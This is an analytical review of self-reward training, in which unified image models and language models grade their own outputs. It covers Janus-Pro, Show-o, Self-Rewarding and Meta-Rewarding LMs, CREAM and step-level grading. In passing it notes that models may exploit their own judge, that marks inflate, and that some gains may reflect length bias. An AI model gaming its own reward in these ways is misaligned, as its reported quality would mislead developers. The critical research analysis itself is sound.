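A model may reject a picture because the picture is bad or because the model misjudges it. To find out which, Han and colleagues showed the rejected pictures to a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and counted how often it rejected them too. At each level of difficulty, Qwen agreed with more than half of every model's rejections, and in some cases with all of them. When humans checked the pictures, their agreement rates differed from Qwen's by an average of 1.01 percentage points on easy prompts, 8.21 on medium prompts and 19.67 on hard ones, so Qwen's judgments of the science pictures are doubtful. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap between understanding and drawing comes mainly from weak drawing.

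The conclusion is plausible, but the check is weaker than it looks. Some of the agreement rates rest on very few pictures. Judging by its rejection rates on the science prompts, Janus-Pro rejected only four pictures in physics, one in chemistry and three in biology. Qwen agreed with almost none of the biology rejections by Janus-Pro or VILA-U. BLIP3-o's agreement with Qwen may partly reflect their shared Qwen2.5-VL origins.

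Agreement above 50% is also weak evidence that a judge can tell good pictures from bad. If 70% of a model's pictures are wrong, a judge that rejects pictures at random will be correct in about 70% of its rejections. The agreement rate needs to be higher than the share of all the model's pictures that Qwen would reject.

The largest omission is that Qwen checked only the pictures the judge rejected. A self-reward loop trains on the accepted pictures, so the damage comes from bad pictures that the judge accepted.

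### A lenient judge looks unified

In terms of the generator's accuracy $p$ and the judge's true- and false-positive rates, the score is

$$\text{non-unification score}=p\,(1-\text{TPR})+(1-p)\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

The score mixes the quality of the drawing with the quality of the judging, so very different models can get the same result. Here are four invented ones:

| Model | Pictures right | TPR | FPR | Non-unification score | Rejections that are correct |
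|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws well, judges perfectly | 95% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5% | 100% |
| Draws badly, approves nearly everything | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 5% | 100% |
| Draws badly, judges at random | 30% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% | 70% |
| Draws badly, judges perfectly | 30% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 70% | 100% |

The last model has the worst score even though it is the best candidate for self-reward. The second model looks as unified as the first and would pass the Qwen check perfectly, but it would learn almost nothing from its own judgments.

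Show-o seems close to the second model. It rejected between 0% and 6% of its pictures on every subtask that Han and colleagues report. Their GenEval results allow a comparison between how many pictures fail the benchmark's own grader and how many the model rejects:

| GenEval task | Show-o: fail | Show-o: rejected by itself | Janus-Pro: fail | Janus-Pro: rejected by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
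| One object | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Two objects | 19.2% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| Counting | 23.8% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% |
| Colours | 14.9% | 0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Position | 72.0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Colours matched to objects | 47.0% | 0% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

On position prompts, GenEval's grader fails 72% of Show-o's pictures, while Show-o itself rejects only 2%. Show-o therefore accepts at least 70 of every 72 failures, and keeping only the pictures it accepts would raise accuracy from 28% to 28.6% at best. GenEval's grader makes mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain a difference this large.

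Janus-Pro's judge is no better at checking counts, where it accepts at least 93% of failed pictures. It may be much more useful for checking whether objects have the right colours. If all its rejections there are correct, keeping only the accepted pictures would raise accuracy from 71% to about 89%.

Other researchers have looked for measures that don't depend on a yes-or-no verdict. In *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025), the model describes an image and draws a new one from its own description, and its score is how closely the two images match. Approving everything doesn't help the model here. But a poor match could come from a vague description or a bad drawing, so the score doesn't show which branch caused it. *Unison* (2026) tests internal consistency by pairing detailed questions about images with drawing tasks.

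### Asking for the same answer in words and in pictures

GapEval, from *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does not use self-judgment. It has 646 questions that a model can answer either in text or with an image. One question shows a kitchen scene and asks the model to describe or draw it without the fruit knife. A counting question shows three ducks and two birds and asks for the numbers to be swapped, in words or in a picture. Other questions test world knowledge, such as which animal cancer researchers commonly use because of its genetic similarity to humans, or reasoning, such as what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows across one end.

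GPT-5-mini marked every answer right or wrong, and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 200. Wang and colleagues say the study covers nine unified models, but they report results for eleven. On their overall gap score, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-Image-1 had the smallest gap, at 50.61, and OmniGen2 the largest, at 89.47. Bagel scored 71.52.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues first estimate an ability $\theta$ for each kind of answer, using a statistical model from educational testing that allows for the difficulty of the task. They turn the difference into a raw gap between 0 and 1, and then adjust it:

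$$G=\frac{|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{image}}|}{1+|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{image}}|},\qquad \text{logit}(G')=\text{logit}(G)+2f-2s$$

Here $\text{logit}(G)=\ln\frac{G}{1-G}$, $f$ is the share of questions the model gets wrong both ways, and $s$ is the share it gets right both ways. The absolute value hides which ability is stronger. The adjustment is large enough to turn a raw gap of 0.5 into 88 out of 100 if the model fails every question both ways, or 12 if it answers every question correctly both ways.

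A high gap score can simply mean that a model is bad at the task. On counting, Emu3.5 answered 3% of questions correctly in text and none in images, yet its gap score was 93. GPT-Image-1 had a far bigger difference on world knowledge, with 96% of questions answered correctly in text and 68% in images, but its gap score was 44.

The underlying accuracies are more informative. Subtracting the questions a model got right both ways from those it got right in text leaves the ones it got right only in text. The same subtraction works for images. All figures are percentages of questions.

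| Category | Bagel: text only | Bagel: image only | OmniGen2: text only | OmniGen2: image only | GPT-Image-1: text only | GPT-Image-1: image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 35.9 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 5.6 | 29.2 | 1.4 |
| Counting | 14.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Instruction following | 12.8 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 51.6 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning | 33.2 | 2.9 | 16.0 | 3.2 | 22.0 | 5.1 |

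On world knowledge and reasoning questions, all three models do much better when they answer in text than when they answer with an image. On more than a third of the world-knowledge questions, Bagel could name or describe the right thing but not draw it. The GPT-Image-1 results may compare two different models, because in the published examples GPT-5-mini writes the text answers.

Instruction following is the exception. Bagel and OmniGen2 were better at editing a picture than at describing how it would look after the edit. In one wrong answer, the description still includes the knife that the model was supposed to remove. Describing an imagined picture is an odd test of understanding, though. A judge sees the finished picture and only has to notice whether the knife is still there.

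Self-reward may work badly for counting, because the models are poor at both understanding and drawing on counting tasks. Bagel's text answers were right 17% of the time and GPT-Image-1's 25%. These questions are harder than checking one picture for three carrots, since the model has to count two kinds of object and swap the numbers. But the test images were also generated, by Qwen-Image, so a model that often miscounts objects in them will probably miscount in its own images too.

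### Knowledge that stays on one side

If the two branches drew on the same knowledge, teaching a model a fact in one direction should help in the other. Wang and colleagues tested this on Show-o, OmniGen2 and Bagel in two ways.

In the first experiment, the researchers taught the models about obscure landmarks, people and organisms. They started with about 2,000 and kept about 100 that none of the models could recognise or draw. In the second, they taught the models something false by swapping the names of about 50 pairs of familiar objects, so that "camera" went with pictures of microwaves and vice versa. They trained the models on either questions about images or drawing tasks, then tested them on both.

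The swapped names hardly carried over between answering image questions and drawing. Training on image questions brought large gains on those questions, 0.62 for Bagel and 0.56 for OmniGen2, but left drawing almost unchanged. Training Show-o to draw the swapped objects mostly improved only its drawing. New facts carried over slightly more, but still to a limited extent. Show-o's accuracy on image questions reached about 0.8 within a few thousand steps, while its drawing took much longer to approach that level.

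Training Bagel on only one kind of task destroyed its ability to do the other, so the researchers mixed in Bagel's standard training data for both. Unlike the results for the other two models, Bagel's therefore don't come purely from training on one kind of task.

*GIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for drawing tasks that require reasoning, suggests possible reasons why a gap between understanding and drawing can persist inside one model. Many unified models connect a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow interface, where information may get lost. Training data also consists mostly of finished images with captions, which provide few examples of turning a chain of reasoning into a picture. Either way, the generator needs some training signal to use the information in the understanding branch, and self-reward is one way to supply it.

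### Can a model draw what it doesn't understand?

In the influential paper *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) argued the opposite, that generative models can produce work they don't understand. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

Their claim is about models compared with people. With $g$ for skill at generating and $u$ for skill at understanding on a task $t$, the hypothesis is

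$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

The hypothesis is that a person who could produce work as good as the model's would understand it noticeably better than the model does. This can be true even if the model judges better than it produces. For example, a model that draws correctly 60% of the time and judges correctly 80% of the time fits the hypothesis if an equally skilled human illustrator would judge correctly 98% of the time, though the model could still benefit from self-reward.

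The language experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. We can learn less about unified models from the image experiments because Midjourney drew the pictures and separate models, such as CLIP and BLIP-2, tried to match them to prompts or answer questions about them. Accuracy was still lower at drawing than at choosing the right picture. West and colleagues count the result as support because the judges did worse than people and, they assume, an average person couldn't draw as well as Midjourney.

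The finding most relevant to self-reward is that the judges' accuracy depended heavily on how easy the choices were. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. On images, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from 100% to about 69%, while people stayed accurate throughout. The models are old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current ones. But a self-reward loop presents the harder kind of choice, because a model's pictures for one prompt tend to resemble each other.

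*IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of two to six turns, in which a model alternately drew pictures and answered questions, including questions about what it had just drawn. The pictures got worse as the conversations went on. In one example, they declined steadily while the model's answers about images stayed correct, which is the reverse of the paradox.

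The best recent evidence for the other side concerns fine detail. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared how the two branches of six unified models encode images, using 2,084 pairs of images that differ in a single object, attribute, number or spatial relation. For each pair, they made a control image by changing the same region by the same amount with effects that preserve meaning, such as blurring or brightening. They counted a response as strong when the encoding changed more than twice as much for the meaningful edit as for the control.

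On average, the generation side alone responded strongly in 28.2% of cases, and the understanding side alone in 2.5%. The generation side was ahead for every model and every kind of change, though its advantage in sensitivity was smallest for counting. Responding strongly to a change doesn't mean the generator can draw it correctly. In Bagel, for instance, the generation side uses a compressed version of the pixels, designed to keep enough detail to rebuild the image. The understanding side uses an encoder trained to match images with language, which can discard detail that a caption wouldn't mention.

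The lost detail matters for answering questions. Ru and colleagues gave Bagel's understanding branch access to the generation-side encoding and trained the branch to use it. Accuracy on VStar-Bench, which tests small visual details, reached 47.1%, compared with 39.3% when they used the same training data without the extra encoding. A model judging its own images can't penalise flaws it doesn't detect, so self-reward may do little to reduce small errors even when the model's general understanding is strong.

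### Ranking pictures of the same prompt

To be useful as a reward, the judge's score $s$ has to put better pictures above worse ones when both come from the same model and the same prompt $y$:

$$P\big(s(x_i,y)>s(x_j,y)\;\big|\;x_i\text{ is better than }x_j\big)>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A judge can be accurate overall and still fail this test. Suppose a model draws cats correctly 90% of the time and mirror reflections correctly 20% of the time, and its judge approves every cat and rejects every reflection. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right about 85% of the pictures. But it gives all the cats one score and all the reflections another, so it cannot pick out the better pictures of either subject.

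A good result on an understanding benchmark has the same limitation. The questions are mostly about images the model didn't generate, often photographs, and the wrong answers can be easy to rule out. So a good result doesn't show whether the model can tell its own picture of three carrots from its nearly identical picture of four.

The opposite can happen with a lenient judge. Show-o's judge might be 99% confident in a correct picture and 95% confident in a wrong one. It would accept both, so a yes-or-no score would be the same for each and training couldn't learn from it. The confidences would still rank the pictures correctly, so a low non-unification score doesn't rule out a useful reward either.

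Choosing among several pictures for one prompt is a more direct test. Meng and colleagues found that this selection, called best-of-N sampling, made the pictures in their conversations more accurate. *MODUS* (2026), a model that can also locate objects in images, chooses among its own pictures by its confidence in locating the objects named in the prompt. This confidence often reflects whether the objects are present and, to some extent, their approximate number and position. That would help to reject a picture with no microwave, but an approximate count may not be enough to tell three carrots from four.

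## How does a language model train on its own grades?

Researchers tried training language models on grades the models wrote themselves before they tried it with images. A language model needs no separate branch for judging. It reads a question and an answer, writes a short assessment, and then gives a grade.

### Principles in place of harm labels

The precursor was Anthropic's attempt to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them in two stages.

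In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The assistant then criticises and rewrites its reply, and can repeat this several times with different principles. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model picked the one that better fit a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but the researchers kept human labels for helpfulness. They trained a separate preference model on both sets of labels and used its scores as the reward. A model's judgments therefore shaped the reward, but the model being trained did not grade its own answers as it learned.

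### One model, both jobs

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues dropped the separate preference model. They argued that a frozen reward model limits what the generator can learn, while a model that grades its own outputs could get better at grading as it gets better at generating. Their procedure, which they ran on Llama 2 70B, had six steps.

1. Seed training: the base model learns from 3,200 human-written answers in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and from 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant ranks its answers but doesn't explain the rankings. An early version of the model therefore wrote justifications and marks, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human order.
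2. Prompts: a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
3. Answers: the model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
4. Grades: the same model marks each answer out of five, three times, and the researchers average the marks.
5. Pairs: the answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. If the averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
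6. Update: DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model returns to the third step with new prompts.

The seed-trained model, M1, produced 3,964 pairs to train M2, which produced 6,942 pairs to train M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the seed training, so only two rounds used self-reward.

Under the grading instruction, the model adds up points for each answer. It gives one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering the question's basic elements, being clear and well organised in the manner of an AI assistant, and being expert with nothing superfluous. None of the five criteria explicitly mentions correctness. Before the model had seen any grading examples, using this instruction led it to order 65.1% of answer pairs as people did, compared with only 26.6% for an older instruction that described five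 levels of quality.

The loop also depended on outside help from the human seed data, the fixed prompt writer, and Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues checked on 30 examples that their own models could write new prompts. Without the grading examples, the model's marks mostly converged on 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs.

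The rejected answers mattered too. When the researchers left them out and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that had scored five out of five, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### What improved over the rounds

AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench test general helpfulness, and GPT-4 graded both. The other rows compare the model with human rankings or known answers.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
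|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judging: answer pairs ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Natural Questions, trivia | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

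The judge improved mostly before the loop began, when the seed grading examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The three points it gained later are hard to interpret because the test used answers that people had written. The test is therefore only indirect evidence of self-reward fidelity, which concerns the model's own current answers.

The model mostly got worse on tasks with known answers. Yuan and colleagues ran nine such benchmarks, and between M1 and M3 scores fell on seven, stayed flat on MMLU and rose by less than a point on the other. The researchers point out that their training prompts resembled Open Assistant conversations, which have little to do with these tests. Several of the benchmarks also measure which option the model gives the highest probability, which is different from writing a good answer. That difference doesn't explain the result on GSM8K,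 where the model has to produce the number.

The experiment used only one base model and two rounds of self-reward, and it included no safety evaluation. Average answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues did not establish how much of the higher win rate came from length. They also did not test whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge.

Later researchers have replaced the original recipe part by part. Some changed how the judge learns, and others changed which answers go into a pair or how much of an answer each grade covers. Pan and colleagues' 2026 image loop drops the rounds of DPO and instead computes a self-reward during GRPO.

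### Training the judge as well

In the 2024 loop, DPO trains the model only on answers, so the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model grades its own grades. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model compares its written assessments two at a time and picks the one that better follows the grading instruction. The researchers convert these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the highest- and lowest-rated assessments become a DPO pair, so the model learns to judge the same way it learns to answer.

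The researchers also tried to stop answers from growing. Their rule treats all marks near the top as equally good and picks the shortest of those answers as the preferred one:

$$\text{top tier}=\big[(1-\rho)\,s_{\max}+\rho\,s_{\min},\ s_{\max}\big]$$

If the marks range from 3 to 5 and $\rho=0.4$, any answer with a mark of at least 4.2 is in the top tier. The rejected answer is the longest one near the bottom, which here means a mark of 3.8 or less.

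Meta-rewarding raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, while plain self-rewarding with length control reached 35.5%. It isn't clear that the meta-judge caused the difference. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the two methods were 0.6 points apart after the third. Most of the lead appeared in the fourth round, when the meta-rewarding run used a length-control setting of $\rho=0.4$ and the plain run used 0.1. That mismatch may explain some of the lead, although a setting of 0.3 barely helped the plain run.

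Direct tests of judging gave mixed results. When each final model picked its best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding model 64.50% of the time and with the plain model 64.44% of the time. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had chosen, the meta-rewarding judge was 4.5 points ahead, a difference of about eight pairs.

Training the judge on its own meta-judgments also made it give higher marks. The meta-judge chose the assessment with the higher mark 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. Average marks on the same kind of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The model also started giving marks such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole points.

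A five-point scale is crude, but researchers kept using it. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, reuses the 2024 grading instruction. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this crudeness with Llama-3.1-70B as judge. The judge's marks for two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them in 23.32% of cases. Often it gave both answers the same mark but preferred one when comparing them directly.

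Their remedy is to ask for marks on a finer scale and use the average mark implied by the judge's probabilities:

$$s=\sum_{k} k\,P(\text{mark}=k)$$

Suppose the judge's most likely mark for each of two answers is 4, with probability 0.6. If the remaining probability is on 5 for one answer and on 3 for the other, their average marks, weighted by probability, are 4.4 and 3.6. This method cut conflicts to 14.89%. The self-rewarding experiments estimate the same average more slowly, by grading an answer three or 11 times and averaging the marks.

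*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists unsolved problems with grading grades, including its cost, its sensitivity to the wording of instructions and the biases that models share. Shared bias is the most serious of these for self-reward, because when the same model is both judge and meta-judge, it has no independent way to detect a mistake it makes in both roles.

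### When both answers in a pair are nearly equal

DPO learns from the difference between a preferred answer $x_w$ and a rejected answer $x_l$. For one pair, the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_w\mid y)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_l\mid y)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. At the start of a round, the model and its reference copy are identical, so $\hat r=0$ and the weight $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is 0.5 for every pair. The size of the first update therefore depends on the bracket.

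A toy model shows what happens to it. Suppose an answer's log-probability depends on only two features, whether it addresses the question ($a$) and how clear it is ($b$):

$$\log\pi_\theta(x\mid y)=\theta_1a+\theta_2b-\log Z$$

The term $\log Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The bracket is then simply the difference between the answers' features. Take $\beta=0.1$:

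| Pair | Preferred $(a,b)$ | Rejected $(a,b)$ | Difference | First update to $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | (1, 0.9) | (0, 0.2) | (1, 0.7) | (0.05, 0.035) |
| Later round | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.005) |

The later update is about 12 times smaller, and it carries no information about how to address the question, because both answers already do. The judge is also more likely to misorder similar answers. If it orders a pair correctly with probability $q$, the average first update is multiplied by $2q-1$. With $q=0.95$ for the early pair and 0.55 for the later one, the useful signal from the later pair is about 110 times weaker. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate by enlarging small updates, but this also enlarges the effect of the judge's mistakes.

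*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this convergence in Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. This happens partly because the model improves, so even its worst answers get better.

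Their method takes the two answers in each pair from models at different stages of training. The rejected answer can come from the initial model, whose quality doesn't rise. The researchers then use DPO to train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it answer the same prompts. Its best answer replaces the preferred one if the current model gives it a higher mark. A second DPO run starts again from the current model and uses the improved pairs.

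Two rounds of this method raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate to 29.44%, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of plain self-rewarding with similar compute. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since using them without a future model reached 29.06%, though that took four rounds. With Llama 3.1 70B, the advantage was less than one point (33.66% against 32.91%). The design also carries a risk, because old and new answers may differ in style as well as quality, and DPO has no way to separate the two.

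### When the preference itself is unreliable

DPO uses the grades only to decide which answer in a pair is preferred, so a pair scoring 4.0 and 3.9 gets the same initial weight as one scoring 5 and 1. If two answers are equally good but very different, the update is still full-sized and its direction is nearly random. GRPO has a similar problem because it divides by the spread of the scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 still produce advantages of about 1.41 for the highest and −1.41 for the lowest.

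Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, look for such pairs by checking whether the model changes its mind. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five answers to every prompt, and $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order. The loss then combines ordinary DPO with DPO on the reversed pair:

$$L=C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(x_w,x_l)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(x_l,x_w)$$

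Ordinary DPO keeps increasing $\hat r$. This loss is lowest where $\sigma(\hat r)=C$, so with $C=0.73$, $\hat r$ stops increasing at about 1, and with $C=0.5$ the model learns no preference. In practice the method averages $C$ over all prompts, so it discounts every preference in a round equally, however stable it is.

The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, which were too weak to grade well in writing. When the researchers tried written grades, performance fell in the first round. CREAM and its baseline therefore rank answers by how much their probability has risen since the initial model, the same kind of score that Razin and colleagues used for Hamiltonian cycles. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also analyses a reward based on log-probability, so its guarantees apply to the model's confidence, not to written grades.

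The seed-trained Llama-3 averaged 80.24% on five benchmarks with known answers. After five rounds of plain self-rewarding, its average had fallen to 68.59%. CREAM's discount prevented this drop and produced a modest gain, to 82.73% after five rounds, slightly below its peak of 83.65%.

But a model with a stable misconception would also get a high $C$, because $C$ measures agreement between rounds rather than correctness. This limit shows in the results for Llama-2. In two rounds, CREAM raised its average from 49.35% to 50.51%, while an outside reward model with access to the correct labels raised it to 59.35%.

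### Grading one step at a time

A single mark for a long solution doesn't identify which step was wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model compare individual steps instead. At each point in a maths problem, the model generates six possible next steps and compares every pair. The steps with the most and fewest wins become the preferred and rejected examples, and the solution continues from the preferred one. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. DPO then trains the model to favour the preferred step over the rejected one, given the problem and the solution so far.

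Comparing steps seems easier than marking whole solutions. In a check with GPT-4o, step comparisons agreed with people 88% of the time, while marks for whole solutions agreed 32% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a comparison has fewer possible outcomes than a mark.

Three rounds of training on step-by-step grades raised Qwen2.5-Math 72B's average over six maths benchmarks from 55.9% to 60.6%. With whole-answer grading, the same base model fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. This contrast is less reliable than it looks, because the average counts every benchmark equally and two of them are tiny, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The step-graded model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, which account for about four-fifths of its gain. The decline under whole-answer grading also comes largely from three problems in these two tests. The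 7-billion-parameter model also gained more from step grading (4.4 points) than from whole-answer grading (1.2 points).

The judge's skill came mainly from other models. Zhang and colleagues created its training examples by using a reward model trained on step-by-step labels to find good and bad steps, and OpenAI's o1 to write the assessments. Training on these seed examples raised the 72B model's accuracy at judging steps from 73.4% to 95.6%, and it was still there after three rounds of self-reward.

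### Tests with a grader and tests with an answer

Most of these experiments report GSM8K scores, so the two kinds of test can be compared. Each row starts with the seed-trained model and ends with the last round. Base models and graders differ across rows, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Method and model | Self-reward rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 2 | 9.94 → 20.44 | 60.3 → 57.7 |
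| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 4 | 25.10 → 39.45 | – |
| Plain self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 5.96 → 19.69 | 53.0 → 55.0 |
| Temporal, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.96 → 29.44 | 53.0 → 56.3 |
| Plain self-rewarding by probability, Llama 3 | 5 | – | 78.4 → 59.3 |
| CREAM, Llama 3 | 5 | – | 78.4 → 82.5 |
| Whole-answer grading, Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 3 | – | 92.9 → 92.8 |
| Step grading, Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 3 | – | 92.6 → 93.7 |

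Win rates rose by 10 to 23 points wherever researchers measured them, while changes in maths accuracy ranged from a 19-point drop to a 4-point gain. The temporal method beat plain self-rewarding by nearly 10 points on AlpacaEval but by only 1.3 on GSM8K, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of that size.

The higher win rates could reflect biases that the judge and the outside grader share, such as favoring long answers or a model's own style. Length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because plain self-rewarding in the temporal experiments gained 13.7 points on the raw win rate and still gained 11.2 after adjustment for length. People also preferred the later models in a blind comparison by Yuan and colleagues, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers did the judging themselves.

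A better explanation is that the two kinds of test reward different things. The five-point instruction favours relevant, complete and well-organised answers, and a model can learn to write these more consistently without knowing anything new. Yuan and colleagues think their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. On a maths problem, a well-organised answer gets no credit if the final number is wrong. Models trained with CREAM or step grading, which both used maths questions, scored higher on GSM8K than the same models trained with plain self-rewarding. But the plain versions had maths questions too, and the temporal method also scored slightly higher without any specially collected maths data, so the choice of prompts can't be the only reason for the higher scores.

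## How does the understanding branch score an image and train the generator?

An image model can score a picture without writing anything, unlike the language models in Yuan and colleagues' loop, which wrote an assessment before each grade. The understanding branch assigns a probability to every word it might produce, and researchers can turn those probabilities into a single score for the picture. Han and colleagues ask the model whether the picture matches the prompt and use the probability that it answers yes. Pan and colleagues measure how likely the model is to describe the picture in the exact words of the prompt.

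### A yes-or-no verdict

In outline, Han and colleagues' algorithm is a filter: any picture that the judge marks 1 (a match) rather than 0 can enter the training set. In practice they record how probable each digit is,

$$s(x,y)=P_\theta(\text{“1”}\mid x,\ \text{question about } y)$$

and use these probabilities to pick from ten pictures per prompt. The picture with the highest probability of a 1 becomes the chosen example, and the one with the highest probability of a 0 becomes the rejected example. If three pictures have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, all of them pass the filter, but the model trains only on the one with 0.99. The method therefore ranks pictures as well as filtering them.

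Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the chosen pictures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs and adds a small term that rewards imitation of the chosen picture. Training changes only the language model that the two branches share. Han and colleagues also tried training the vision encoder and the layers that connect it to the language model, but this did not improve the pictures further. SFT runs for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and DPO for 30, which takes seven to eight hours on four GPUs.

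At epoch 10, the partly trained model retries the discarded prompts, whose first ten pictures all failed. For Janus-Pro-7B, this recovered 1,091 prompts, compared with 603 when only the generator was updated and 649 when only the judge was updated. Some of these recoveries may be luck, because ten new pictures give a prompt another chance even if the model has not changed. Han and colleagues list zero recoveries for the unchanged model, which looks more like a definition than a result measured on new pictures.

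The method was tested on Janus-Pro-7B and Show-o. The T2I-CompBench++ column shows the average over six categories, and "replay" means returning to discarded prompts.

| Training | Janus-Pro: T2I-CompBench++ | Janus-Pro: GenEval | Show-o: T2I-CompBench++ | Show-o: GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 79.4 | 49.7 | 70.1 |
| SFT | 43.3 | 79.9 | 52.7 | 71.4 |
| SFT with replay | 44.2 | 80.9 | 52.8 | 73.2 |
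| DPO | 35.4 | 79.2 | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| DPO with replay | 35.6 | 80.4 | 52.4 | 72.4 |

SFT greatly improved Janus-Pro's score on T2I-CompBench++, mostly through gains in colour (53.2 to 73.4) and texture (38.6 to 53.9). The score for non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about SFT's effect because every model in the comparison scored between 29 and 32 there. Replay added less than a point for either model.

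The gains on GenEval are much smaller. One likely reason is that the training prompts came from T2I-CompBench++ and so resemble its test prompts. Scores in some GenEval categories fell. Janus-Pro's score for matching colours to objects dropped from 71% to 65% after SFT, although its colour score on T2I-CompBench++ rose by 20 points. Show-o's counting score fell from 76% to 61%, or 12 fewer correct pictures out of 80, while its position score rose from 28% to 37%. On Science-T2I, whose prompts depend on unstated facts, neither model gained more than 1.4 points from any version of the training.

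### Does self-reward beat external rewards?

Han and colleagues report that their method surpasses two models trained with external rewards. Neither comparison supports much of a conclusion.

*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Janus-Pro-7B. The model first writes a plan for the picture, then draws it from the prompt and the plan. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reinforces both steps. The reward is the average score from three outside models. One predicts human preferences, one detects objects, and one answers questions such as "a red dog?" about the picture.

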